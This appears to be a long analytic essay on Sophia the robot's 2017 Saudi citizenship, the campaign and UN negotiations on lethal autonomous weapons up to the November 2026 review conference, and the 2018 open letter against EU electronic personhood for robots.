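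The Saudi government had planned the declaration. Its Center for International Communication, which deals with foreign media, announced the citizenship on Twitter the same day, and the culture and information ministry issued a press release. CGTN's *In a first, Sophia the humanoid robot gets Saudi citizenship* reproduces the tweet.

It is less clear whether Hanson Robotics had also prepared it. Riccio writes that the stunt caught Hanson off guard, but the robot's reply is hard to reconcile with complete surprise. The robot gave a fluent acceptance speech with the correct reason for gratitude, and a chatbot that picks templates by keyword is unlikely to have had one for becoming a citizen. Somebody probably wrote the speech beforehand, perhaps only minutes earlier. Hanson may have learned of the plan that day, which would fit both Riccio's account and the reply. In either case, the company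 did not plan the grant, but it took part in the performance.

### A citizenship without papers

The evidence for Sophia's citizenship consists of a press release, a tweet and an announcement by an American journalist on a conference stage. No decree, passport, identity number or register entry is documented. Dezeen, a design magazine, reported at the time that nobody had discussed the details of the citizenship, and the ministry did not answer DW's question about them.

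*Sophia (robot)*, an online encyclopedia entry, states that Sophia became the first robot to receive legal personhood in any country. Riccio writes that the Saudis never defined the citizenship and that it has no legal status, international recognition or value beyond publicity. The evidence better supports Riccio. The claim of personhood assumes that Sophia must be a person because Saudi Arabia called it a citizen and citizens are persons. That would follow if the kingdom had changed the robot's legal position, but there is no sign that it did. Hanson Robotics continued to build, hire out and repair the machine as its property.

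Because there were several copies of Sophia, it was also unclear which entity had become a citizen. Hanson Robotics used the name for a character and for every machine that played it. The citizen could have been the machine on the stage in Riyadh, in which case the other copies were not Saudi citizens, or it could have been the character, a collection of scripts, software and facial designs that the company could revise whenever it liked. Any real grant of rights would have had to settle this, as would the register of robots that the European Parliament had proposed in February. The Saudi announcement left the question open, as one would expect if no official ever had to apply the grant.

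The citizenship was useful for marketing. By April 2018, APB (2018), an agency for speakers and celebrities, was advertising Sophia as "the world's first and only robot citizen". Reporters repeated the phrase without asking what it meant. HeraldK's *AI robot debuts at Seoul forum* described the robot as a full citizen of Saudi Arabia.

### The reactions

Saudis were among the first to object. Social media users used the news to criticise male guardianship, the rules under which a woman needed permission from a father, husband or other male relative for major decisions. One Arabic hashtag presented Sophia as calling for an end to the system. Others asked why the robot could appear in public without a headscarf or the long robe called an abaya. Sophia's head was bare because its motors would have overheated under a scarf. Riccio calls the symposium an exclusively male event, but The Irish Times'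 *Saudi Arabia becomes first country to grant a robot citizenship* noted footage of female speakers, some of whom were not wearing those garments either. Sophia's dress still contrasted with that of women outside the hall. Critics also compared the robot's instant naturalisation with the treatment of migrant workers and stateless people who had lived in the kingdom for most of their lives and could not become citizens.

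These complaints were about people and did not depend on whether machines can have rights. A government had given symbolic membership to a rented exhibit while withholding real membership from residents. Cato Unbound, a magazine of debate, recalled in April 2018 that critics had also quickly pointed out how little Saudi citizenship offered compared with citizenship in a liberal democracy.

People inside Hanson Robotics made the same point. Most of Sophia's writers were women, and by Riccio's account they objected strongly and lobbied the company to give the citizenship back. The company refused, which Riccio attributes to its constant need for investment and the large amount Neom promised. The writers instead added replies on women's rights, racial equality, animals and the environment to the chatbot, so a robot that owed some of its fame to the Saudi state now had prepared opinions on inequality.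 Riccio concedes that these replies had little effect in the world.

Academics objected on other grounds. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics specialist then at the University of Bath, dismissed the citizenship as "obviously bullshit". Her serious objection was the one Chesterman illustrates with the driverless car, which she extended from damages to companies' tax bills. It applies far more to electronic persons than to Sophia, since no one was trying to sue the robot. Abbass (2017), in *This AI professor shares the concerns with giving a robot citizenship*, was surprised by a grant that came so soon after the kingdom had promised $500 billion for a city of robots.

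In January 2018 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, said Sophia was to AI what conjuring is to real magic, and accused a news site that had interviewed the robot of complicity in a scam. He was right that readers learn nothing about the robot's beliefs from an interview with a keyword-matching chatbot. But his verdict on the machinery was harsher than the evidence justified. The face tracking, speech recognition and expressive skin all worked to some degree, and Hanson had developed the skin over many years.

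Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at the University of Sheffield, called Sophia a show robot in Forbes in November 2018 and warned that its appearances before governments could mislead officials. If they believe that a machine can already converse and hold opinions, they may write rules for machines that do not exist and neglect those that do. Riccio's own material gives this some support. In the speech to the NATO command, Sophia said that AI would help to analyse huge volumes of data and improve decisions. That was a fair prediction about AI in general, but one of the company's writers had composed it, and Sophia could do none of the things it described. Riccio observes that neither Sophia nor Arnold Schwarzenegger, with whom it shared a scripted dialogue in Ukraine in 2017, was qualified to discuss the future of humans and robots.

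Still, Sharkey warned of a risk. Showing that the harm occurred would require a law or policy based on a false belief about the robot, and no such case is documented.

### Art, research or salesmanship

Hanson and Goertzel did not claim that Sophia thought like a human being, at least when a specialist asked. Goertzel told reporters that the robot did not have general intelligence. He defended its appearance by arguing that it made people feel such intelligence might be possible, which a lecture on probabilistic logic would not do. Hanson presented his robots as platforms for studying how people respond to lifelike machines. He also called Sophia "simultaneously real and a work of aspirational fiction", and argued that a character limited to the robotics of the day could not express what robots might become.

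Riccio also defends Sophia on artistic grounds. He thinks people should not measure the robot against the best AI systems, just as they do not ask whether an actor feels what a part requires. He asks himself whether he was complicit in a deception and answers that it is a matter of perception.

This answer would work for a play, because theatre audiences know that a writer supplied the lines. But the UN presented Sophia at a summit about the uses of AI, and Sorkin interviewed it in the format he would have used for a chief executive. Most people in those audiences were not told who had written Sophia's lines. Hanson Robotics could easily have removed the objection by announcing before each appearance whether the robot was running on a script. The research defence has a similar gap, because an experiment on human reactions would need somebody to record and analyse them, and a paid appearance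 at a bank's seminar was a poor setting for that.

In *The political choreography of the Sophia robot* (2021), the philosophers of technology Jaana Parviainen and Mark Coeckelbergh interpreted Sophia's tour as a performance that served a growing market for social robots, which are built to interact with people, and the governments promoting the industry. They thought arguments about the robot's mind or rights missed this purpose. In their view, the citizenship was part of an advertising campaign, and philosophers who debated robot citizenship in earnest were helping to publicise the product.

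Much of Riccio's evidence fits the reading of Sophia's publicity as a campaign to build a market. He describes a writing team that tried both to create a thoughtful character and to "keep the cash flowing", aims that often conflicted. For corporate events, one or two of the writers worked on the script with the sponsor, and the company reused one corporate speech for the next client with the names changed. The Saudi side fits even better, since the summit existed to attract capital. The reading is weaker when it comes to products, because Hanson Robotics made little headway with mass-produced toys, including a miniature Sophia, and Riccio expected larger companies to buy it out or crowd it out of the field. The company did succeed in selling Sophia's appearances at events. It seems to have been less concerned with staging a political performance than with getting its next booking, which governments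 and corporations were happy to provide for their own purposes.

### What lawmakers did with Sophia

The clearest recorded link between Sophia and a legislature is in South Korea. On 30 January 2018 the robot appeared at a forum in Seoul wearing a hanbok, the traditional Korean dress, and was interviewed by Park Young-sun, a senior member of the governing Democratic Party. *AI robot Sophia speaks about her future in South Korea* (Jun, 2018) reports that Park had submitted a bill in July 2017 to give robots "legal status as electronic human beings". The robot's replies included statements that robots deserve respect and that legislators should act quickly, and a wish that Park's law would pass very soon.

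Sophia's citizenship cannot have prompted Park's bill, which she submitted three months before the Riyadh announcement. Park said that the bill followed moves around the world to prepare for life with robots, and she mentioned responsibility for crimes and copyright in works that robots create. The European Parliament's resolution is the more likely model, because it came five months before the bill and used nearly the same term, although Jun does not report that she named it. Sophia had been famous since 2016 and may have made the subject seem more pressing, but none of Park's stated reasons depends on the robot.

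The forum shows a different kind of influence. Park already had a bill and used a celebrity to publicise it, as politicians often do with actors and athletes. Unusually, this celebrity had an interest in the outcome. If Sophia's reply was scripted or chosen from prepared answers, as most of its words were, people working for a robot manufacturer had written an endorsement of a law on the legal status of robots. Under some versions of such a law, a manufacturer could owe less when its products do harm. If a company spokesman had made the same case, the audience would have recognised it as lobbying.

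The endorsement had no visible effect. South Korean law still recognised only humans and corporations as persons in May 2024, when Kim Woong, a member of the rival People Power Party, proposed an "Electronic Human Rights Bill" that would have added AI. Kim submitted it on 27 May, two days before the parliamentary term ended, knowing that it would lapse. Asia Business Daily's *Feel Free to Copy* reports that he hoped someone would copy it in the next parliament. He cited AI's growing ability to make judgements and the need to decide whether its user or its creator should be liable for damage, a question that had also concerned the European Parliament in 2017.

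Heads of government also met Sophia, mostly to promote industry. Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, received it in late 2017. Abiy Ahmed, the prime minister of Ethiopia, brought it to Addis Ababa to encourage a young technology sector, and small Ethiopian companies did about a quarter of the robot's programming. That work was more tangible than any effect the robot had on legislation. Merkel's meeting with the robot in Dresden produced photographs and news reports.

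No comparable link to a bill is documented for the British and European parliaments. This is only weak evidence that Sophia had no influence there, since members can mention a famous robot in a debate without affecting a law. The experts who wrote to the European Commission in April 2018 listed a "right to citizenship" among the human rights they did not want robots to have. Sophia's Saudi citizenship may have influenced that wording.

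The citizenship had a stronger effect on how people discussed robots' legal status, a question legislators had already raised. *AI Citizen Sophia and Legal Status* (Katznelson, 2017), written for a health law centre at Harvard two weeks after the event, compared the "ostensibly granted" citizenship with the European Parliament's electronic persons, as did Dezeen. The debate had already begun, as headlines from 2016 and January 2017 show, although the British Council later credited the stunt with opening a huge one. After Riyadh, people associated the debate with a particular robot. This did not help the electronic personhood proposal in Brussels, which concerned insurance funds and defendants, because readers now encountered it alongside a robot that joked about Elon Musk and appeared to have more freedom than Saudi women.

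### Sophia in 2026

Sophia has kept working, although it no longer stands out as it did in 2017. In July 2023 it was one of nine humanoid robots at a press conference in Geneva, again under the International Telecommunication Union. When asked about rebellion, Ameca, another robot built for conversation, replied that its creator was kind to it. The provocative claim this time was about leadership rather than world domination, and Asia Business Daily headlined its report *Robots Are Better Than Humans as Leaders*. By then anyone could use a chatbot that handled long sentences far better than Sophia had in Riyadh.

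Sophia's citizenship is still as undefined as it was when it was announced. Nothing on record shows that Saudi Arabia has withdrawn it or attached any rights or duties to it.

On 29 April 2026 Sophia sang three songs with the Hong Kong Baptist University Symphony Orchestra at a concert for the university's seventieth anniversary. Between songs, the robot's remarks described how it and its music coach had written the lyrics with other musicians. Baterna (2026) responded unfavourably in *Live Hong Kong Concert Highlights How Creepy Humanoid Robots Really Are*. In the South China Morning Post, Ho's *Meet Sophia the singing robot* (2026) described Sophia much as one would a promising young singer and introduced it as a social robot from a Hong Kong company. The conductor, Johnny Poon, had first come across Sophia in a video that the same newspaper released the year before.

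## The 2017 campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. By 2017 diplomats were already discussing such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans particular arms. They had held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had been asking for a ban since 2013.

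The talks were therefore already under way when scientists and company founders turned to publicity in 2017 to speed them up and steer them towards a ban. Some AI experts despised the showmanship around Sophia, but several of the best known wrote to attract press coverage of autonomous weapons, and one helped to make a film about them.

### Two open letters

AI and robotics researchers published the first letter in July 2015 at a conference in Buenos Aires, through the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control and predicted that without one, such weapons would become as common as the Kalashnikov rifle. More than 3,000 researchers eventually signed, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

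Governments had no common idea of what they were discussing, an obstacle that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in a commentary that month (CNAS (2015)). Some believed that existing systems counted as autonomous weapons, while the United Kingdom said that such weapons "do not and may never" exist.

The second letter came from industry. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, released it at the opening of another AI conference in Melbourne in August 2017. The organisers counted 116 signatories, all founders of robotics or AI companies, from 26 countries. The copy on the Future of Life Institute's website, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), lists 110. Besides Musk, the signatories included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of Google's DeepMind, according to *Leaders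 of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017). Only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada, had formally called for a ban before, according to the institute's press release.

The founders addressed the convention's member states. They welcomed the new expert group, offered it technical advice and regretted that its first meeting, due to begin that day, had been cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions. They warned that autonomous weapons threatened to become "the third revolution in warfare" and that despots, terrorists and hackers could turn them on innocent people. They begged governments to find a way to protect everyone from these dangers.

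The word "ban" does not appear in that plea. It came from the press release, as Fortune (2017) noticed, and the headlines repeated it. The difference probably helped the campaign, since a founder unsure about a treaty could sign the milder text while the organisers presented every signature as support for prohibition. Musk's name also helped a great deal. The Washington Times (2017) opened its report with him rather than Walsh, who had organised the letter. Nathalie Nevejans later modelled her own letter against electronic persons on Musk's.

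### "Slaughterbots"

The expert group finally met in November 2017. On the Monday of the week it met, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, presented the short film "Slaughterbots" at a Geneva event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

The Future of Life Institute paid for the film, and Russell wrote a one-page outline for it. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he said that little of the outline survived and that the production company came up with the opening scene.

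The film opens like a product launch, with a chief executive on stage demonstrating, to applause, a tiny drone that finds and kills a chosen person. Television reports then show unknown attackers using such drones against politicians of one party and students who have shared political material online. In the last minute Russell appears as himself and warns that the technology already exists and that there is little time to act.

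The film received wide press coverage, including in The Guardian, and think tanks discussed it, according to *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), a notice from CHAI, Russell's own research centre. The film was more candid than Sophia's interviews in one respect, because the institute openly described it as fiction (Cussins, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, 2017). But Russell's closing speech presented the danger as real, and a viewer could reasonably conclude that he expected roughly these events unless governments signed a treaty.

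### Was the film misleading?

Paul Scharre thought so. He worked at the Center for a New American Security and had led the Pentagon working group behind the American policy on autonomy in weapons. His article of December 2017, which CNAS (2017) excerpted, called the film "very much science fiction" and said that its polished production hid "leaps of logic". He argued that the story needed four things to be true together:

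- governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- nobody would develop an effective defence;
- governments would fail to keep military weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists would be able to organise large coordinated attacks.

He considered these assumptions doubtful at best. He did think autonomous weapons raised serious questions about the laws of war, the risk of losing control, and human moral responsibility for killing, but he thought the film distracted people from them.

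Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They argued that arms manufacturers would build such weapons if armies wanted them, that weapons made in large numbers usually leak to other buyers, and that attackers might stay ahead of defenders for years. They answered the objection that terrorists do not obey treaties by saying that a treaty would stop factories from producing the weapons on a scale that made them cheap and easy to obtain.

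In his final reply, in February, Scharre wrote that both sides agreed on what was technically feasible and differed at least as much over politics and how institutions would respond as over the science (CNAS (2018)). In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, he also acknowledged that several armed groups had launched mass drone attacks within the previous few weeks (Scharre (2018)).

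Russell's side won the argument about feasibility, which Scharre never contested. It was also closer to the truth about non-state groups and industrial production. Ukraine and Russia have since built millions of cheap drones, although humans steer most of them.

Scharre was right that the film left out everything that might prevent its ending. Armies have developed imperfect defences, and no government has used autonomous drones as a weapon of mass destruction. Nine years after the film, activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts, but widespread use had not followed (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The warning was still not foolish, because a campaigner has good reason to show what could happen if nobody acts, provided the audience knows that is what it is seeing. Russell's closing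 speech made this less clear.

In a debate published by The Conversation, one academic argued that any military use should simply follow the existing law of armed conflict and the Geneva Conventions. This argument did not depend on whether the film was plausible, and it became the main position of the governments that opposed a treaty.

### What governments did next

The expert group held its first meeting in the same week and city as the screening, but the meeting ended with an agreement to keep talking. France and Germany had already proposed a political declaration instead of a treaty.

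The clearest trace of the letters is in a resolution that the European Parliament passed on 12 September 2018 by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. It called for international negotiations on a binding ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and it listed the 2015 and 2017 letters among the documents taken into account. The letters had probably not changed members' minds, because the Parliament had already asked for a ban in February 2014, more than a year before the first letter.

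The resolution was not binding. Member states control their own defence policy, and the European Union later excluded military systems from its AI Act. The official publications of the Netherlands include a copy of the founders' letter (*An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*), which shows only that officials or members of parliament handled it.

The main early result in Geneva was a list of eleven guiding principles. The expert group agreed ten in 2018 and added one, on cooperation between humans and machines, in 2019. The convention's members endorsed the full list that November. They affirmed that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They also agreed not to anthropomorphise the technology when making policy. The European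 Parliament had taken much the same view of responsibility for civil robots in 2017.

Another principle is that governments should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring such weapons, which was the plot of "Slaughterbots". The group wrote this principle nine months after the film was screened. The film may have influenced it, but the timing is weak evidence, since researchers had raised the same danger in 2015 and governments worry about terrorists acquiring almost any new weapon. The principles are not binding and do not forbid anything.

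The Future of Life Institute tried again before the convention's review conference in December 2021 with a sequel, "Slaughterbots – if human: kill()". CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* (2021) announced the sequel and a panel featuring Russell. That conference also ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Supporters of a treaty then took the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution.

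| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems, and the United States was not among the abstainers (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). A year later the United States had changed its position and joined Russia in opposing that session's texts on military AI (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In autumn 2026 a new resolution won 163 votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

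The risks named in these texts resemble those in the letters. In 2025 the states voting in committee expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of weapons to non-state groups (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The campaigners had helped make this language common in diplomacy. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, however, and its members asked the Geneva group to complete the work.

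### The review conference of November 2026

Since 2023 the expert group had been instructed to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN (2025)). This wording let governments draft the contents of a treaty without agreeing that it would be one. A Dutch diplomat called it a "carefully crafted formula" (Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

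In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number at more than 70. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Eleven years earlier, the think tank had identified the lack of a definition as the first problem to solve.

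The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, with a deadline of 2028. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

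In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, described how the proposal was weakened. Løvold wrote that Russia held up the agenda on the Monday, and that by Thursday evening other delegations' alternatives had put every operative part in doubt. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared that nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, under the draft, states would still negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three the prohibitions were gone, and governments would only "elaborate" an instrument.

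Løvold is a partisan witness, and part of the account rests on what delegates said in corridors, but the result matches it. The Associated Press also reported that states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They will decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after drafting it.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate (ICRC (2026)). Tegmark, who defended the film in 2018, complained that states had again thought it enough "to just talk about the issue".

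The Swiss assessment has some merit, because governments have agreed for the first time to write an instrument rather than only its elements. But the campaigners had asked for rules, and no state has accepted a new one.

### Consensus and military interest

Under the convention's practice, one objecting state can block a decision. A proposal backed by 98 governments and opposed by one would fail there, though it would pass easily in the General Assembly. Publicity can win over more people and governments, but that helps little while even one government still objects.

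The likely objectors, Russia and the United States, are also the states with the most to lose, because they are developing these weapons and want freedom to do so. Russia argued in Geneva that the existing law of war is adequate, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Neither needed to persuade the majority. When Russia refused the word "negotiate", the United States did not have to use its own veto, which may be why some reports, such as *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), named only Russia as the blocker.

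Industry's interests also changed. The founders of Google's DeepMind had signed the 2017 letter, but in February 2025 Google revised its AI principles to remove a promise not to build weapons.

One argument for consensus is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and rules on autonomous weapons would achieve little if the leading military powers stayed outside. The convention's main advantage is that it keeps those powers in the negotiations, and its members agreed there to ban blinding lasers in 1995.

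Governments concluded separate treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 because they could not get comparable bans through the convention. Steve Wright, who defended "Slaughterbots" in The Conversation's debate, wrongly credited the convention with both bans. In 2013 the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it.

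Løvold wants states to take the same route for autonomous weapons. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties have had mixed results. Many armies gave up the weapons, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would be quicker to write, but the same fear would discourage the states nearest to a war from signing it.

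## The 2018 open letter against electronic personhood

Nathalie Nevejans copied the form of her letter to the European Commission from Elon Musk's letter on autonomous weapons, but most of her arguments predated his letter. She had presented them to the European Parliament in October 2016, and German robot makers had objected to electronic persons before that.

### The objections of 2016 and 2017

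Three weeks after Mady Delvaux's draft appeared, Patrick Schwarzkopf, head of robotics at the VDMA, the German engineering industry's association, criticised it at a trade fair in Munich. Fortune (2016) reported that he thought a legal framework with electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10. He expected it to be bureaucratic and to stunt the development of robotics, though he agreed that self-driving cars would soon need rules. The VDMA, which represents manufacturers, was among the first opponents of electronic personhood, which critics later called a way for manufacturers to escape liability.

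The Legal Affairs Committee received a longer objection in a study it had commissioned, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016). Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, supported much of the draft, including special liability rules for autonomous robots and a charter of ethics. But she called the idea of robots as legal persons "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate".

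Her main argument was a dilemma. A company can act in law only because humans act for it. If a human also acts for the robot, the electronic person is a roundabout way of reaching someone the victim could have sued directly. If no human does, the law must treat a machine without a will of its own as an actor, which she thought would remain impossible for a long time.

She also asked what rights such a person would have. A robot working in a dangerous place might refuse to go where it could be destroyed. A farm robot might demand leave, and a care robot might want a salary before it looked after anyone, so nobody would buy such machines. These examples depended on the rights in Delvaux's original wording, which the committee struck out three months after Nevejans finished the study. Her study may have contributed to the change, although the timing is the only evidence.

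Nevejans wanted humans to stay liable. She suggested that the designer or producer be responsible for a faulty algorithm, the programmer of an added application for that application, and the user or owner for what happened in use or while the robot was still learning. If several shops had rented the same robot and nobody could tell which had taught it a harmful habit, the rental firm would pay. She added that compulsory insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would serve victims far better than making robots a new kind of legal person.

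Two passages of the study are at odds with the letter she wrote later. In one, she accepted that civil liability law might be harder to apply where damage "cannot be easily traced back to human error", and that whole chapters of it might need rethinking. In the other, she warned that conscious robots could lead to the destruction of humanity, and wanted strict controls on research that might produce them. That warning fits oddly with her complaint that other people had taken their ideas about robots from science fiction, though she did not base her compensation proposals on the warning.

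The European Economic and Social Committee, through which employers, trade unions and other groups advise EU institutions, took up AI on its own initiative. Robohub's *Livestream committee to take stance in the European debate on artificial intelligence* (2017) predicted conflicting views on legal personality at the members' meeting on 31 May 2017. The members adopted an opinion by Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the Workers' Group, that named eleven areas of concern. The press release, EESC's *Artificial Intelligence*, quoted Muller's call for a "human-in-command approach" in which "machines remain machines", but did not mention legal personality. The committee's position paper of January 2019, EESC (2019), opposes any legal personality for robots or AI because it would undermine the preventive effect of liability law and create moral hazard, the temptation to take more risks when somebody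 else bears the consequences.

Joanna Bryson, the AI ethics specialist who dismissed Sophia's citizenship, examined the same concern with two legal scholars in 2017. One of their precedents was the International Tin Council, a legal person that a group of states had created and used to try to control the world tin market. When the price collapsed in the 1980s, the council could not pay its debts. The creditors sued the states in the English courts and lost, because their contracts were with the council, not its members. An electronic person could leave a victim in the same position, with a valid claim against something that has no money but no claim against whoever created it. A human debtor who cannot pay may apologise or go to prison, but neither would mean anything to a machine.

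COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences in the EU, also objected to paragraph 59(f) when the Commission consulted the public on its product liability directive. By the end of 2017, lawyers, trade unionists, engineers and clergy had all objected, but separately and in documents that few people outside Brussels or the universities read.

### How Nevejans gathered the signatures

Early in 2018 the Commission was drafting its first AI strategy, and Nevejans feared that the strategy would include the Parliament's idea. She sat on the ethics committee of the CNRS, the French national research centre, and had published a 1,232-page treatise on the law and ethics of civil robots. According to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), she wrote the letter in March. The letter is dated 5 April.

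In *AI and Robotics*, Nevejans (2018) asked colleagues to sign the letter and wrote that more than 100 "renowned signatories" had already joined. She told them that the Parliament had proposed legal personality for robots as a possible remedy, and copied paragraph 59(f) below her name. Her copy begins at the word "Creating" and omits the paragraph's opening, in which members asked the Commission only to study a list of solutions. A colleague who relied on her message could easily have mistaken one item on that list for the Parliament's recommendation.

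The letter reached the press a week after its date, most likely on Thursday 12 April. *Experts warn Europe*, a CNN report that the American television station WKBW republished, gives the day as a Thursday, and Delvaux replied on Friday the 13th. The addressees included Jean-Claude Juncker, the president of the Commission, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*.

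The number of signatories depends on the date of the count. Gizmodo Australia reported 156, from 14 countries, and Agence Europe reported 162 on 13 April. UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* gave 220 without a date, and RENFORCE Blog gave 257 as of 8 June.

The signatories worked in robotics, AI, industry, law, medicine and ethics. They included Noel Sharkey, the Sheffield professor who called Sophia a show robot later that year, and Sanja Dogramadzi of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Raja Chatila, a former president of the robotics society of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, also signed. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, signed through its president, Elpida Vamvaka.

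The letter's authority came from the mix of professions among its signatories, since it makes claims about both machines and law. The number of signatures deserves less weight, because the website let anyone sign, subject to moderation, and signatories from one profession were not necessarily experts in the other's field. People also signed for different reasons. One attended a seminar on the letter at Utrecht University on 28 May and then signed because they thought paragraph 59(f) needed more cautious drafting and more thorough study. That position is much milder than the letter's description of an electronic person as "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

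The signatories asked for European rules that would protect users of robots and third parties while encouraging the industry. They also wanted lawmakers to weigh the social, psychological and ethical effects of robots as well as the economic ones. The Parliament had asked for nearly the same things, so the dispute was over one option in its resolution, electronic personhood.

### Science fiction and "sensational press announcements"

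The signatories wrote that the Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, misunderstood machines that learn, and based its view of robots on science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements".

The signatories did not say which announcements they meant. Sophia's citizenship, then less than six months old, is the obvious candidate, and the letter may contain a trace of it. In her 2016 study, Nevejans had imagined robots claiming rights to life, dignity, equality with humans, retirement and pay. The rights in the letter are dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship. Citizenship was therefore added between October 2016 and April 2018, and Saudi Arabia made its announcement in that period. But the signatories also appealed to the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which opens with dignity, life and integrity and has a chapter on citizens'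 rights, so they may have been following its headings.

If the signatories did mean Sophia's citizenship, they were wrong about its influence on the Parliament, which had voted eight months earlier. Science fiction may have shaped the resolution's opening lines, but it did not supply the idea of an electronic person. In Leaders League's interview *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018), Delvaux credited the idea to Professor Bertolini, a lawyer at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, which had led the RoboLaw project, and to Alain Bensoussan, a technology lawyer in Paris. They had proposed using the status to raise money for victims when a robot was so autonomous that nobody could be held liable.

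The letter protested against sensational news about robots, but journalists' coverage of it was also sensational, much like their coverage of the resolution. Cuddy's (2018) report for Euronews was titled *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, and the CNN report had "Don't grant robots rights" in its title. The signatories had written mainly about liability and legal models, and human rights were one step in their argument.

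### Was there a gap to fill?

In their first legal claim, the signatories said supporters had justified electronic personhood by wrongly stating that nobody could prove liability for damage done by autonomous, unpredictable and self-learning robots.

The signatories had a good case against that statement. At the Utrecht seminar, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning pointed out that people could still trace human involvement in a robot's actions. The Parliament had defined autonomy as the ability to make and carry out decisions "independently of external control or influence", and RENFORCE Blog asked how a robot could be free of outside influence if somebody had built it. By a loose enough standard, even the Game of Life, a simple simulation in which cells live or die by fixed rules, makes decisions. Kate Darling, a robot ethics expert at Harvard who did not sign the letter, told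 Gizmodo Australia that a cat also makes autonomous decisions, but the law does not hold it responsible.

Members of the Parliament had claimed that the traditional rules would fail in accidents where a robot's autonomous decisions made it impossible to identify who should pay, but the letter turned this into a claim about robots in general. Nevejans herself had accepted in 2016 that self-learning robots would make the cause of some damage harder to establish.

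Even when proof is possible in principle, an injured person may also be unable to obtain it. A patient injured by a care robot may need an expert to read its logs, a lawyer to get them from the manufacturer, and money for both. The signatories did not address this problem. The Commission's experts, who reported on liability the following year, took it seriously but still saw no need for a new kind of legal person.

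### The human, the company and the trust

In the rest of their legal argument, the signatories considered each existing model for a legal person, or something like one, and rejected it.

The signatories argued that a robot with the status of a natural person would hold human rights, which would contradict the Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights. James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called this circular because it amounts to claiming that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. He added that if the signatories meant robots' rights might conflict with people's, the same is true of all rights. Hughes agreed that the robots of 2018 had no moral standing but objected to ruling it out for every future machine.

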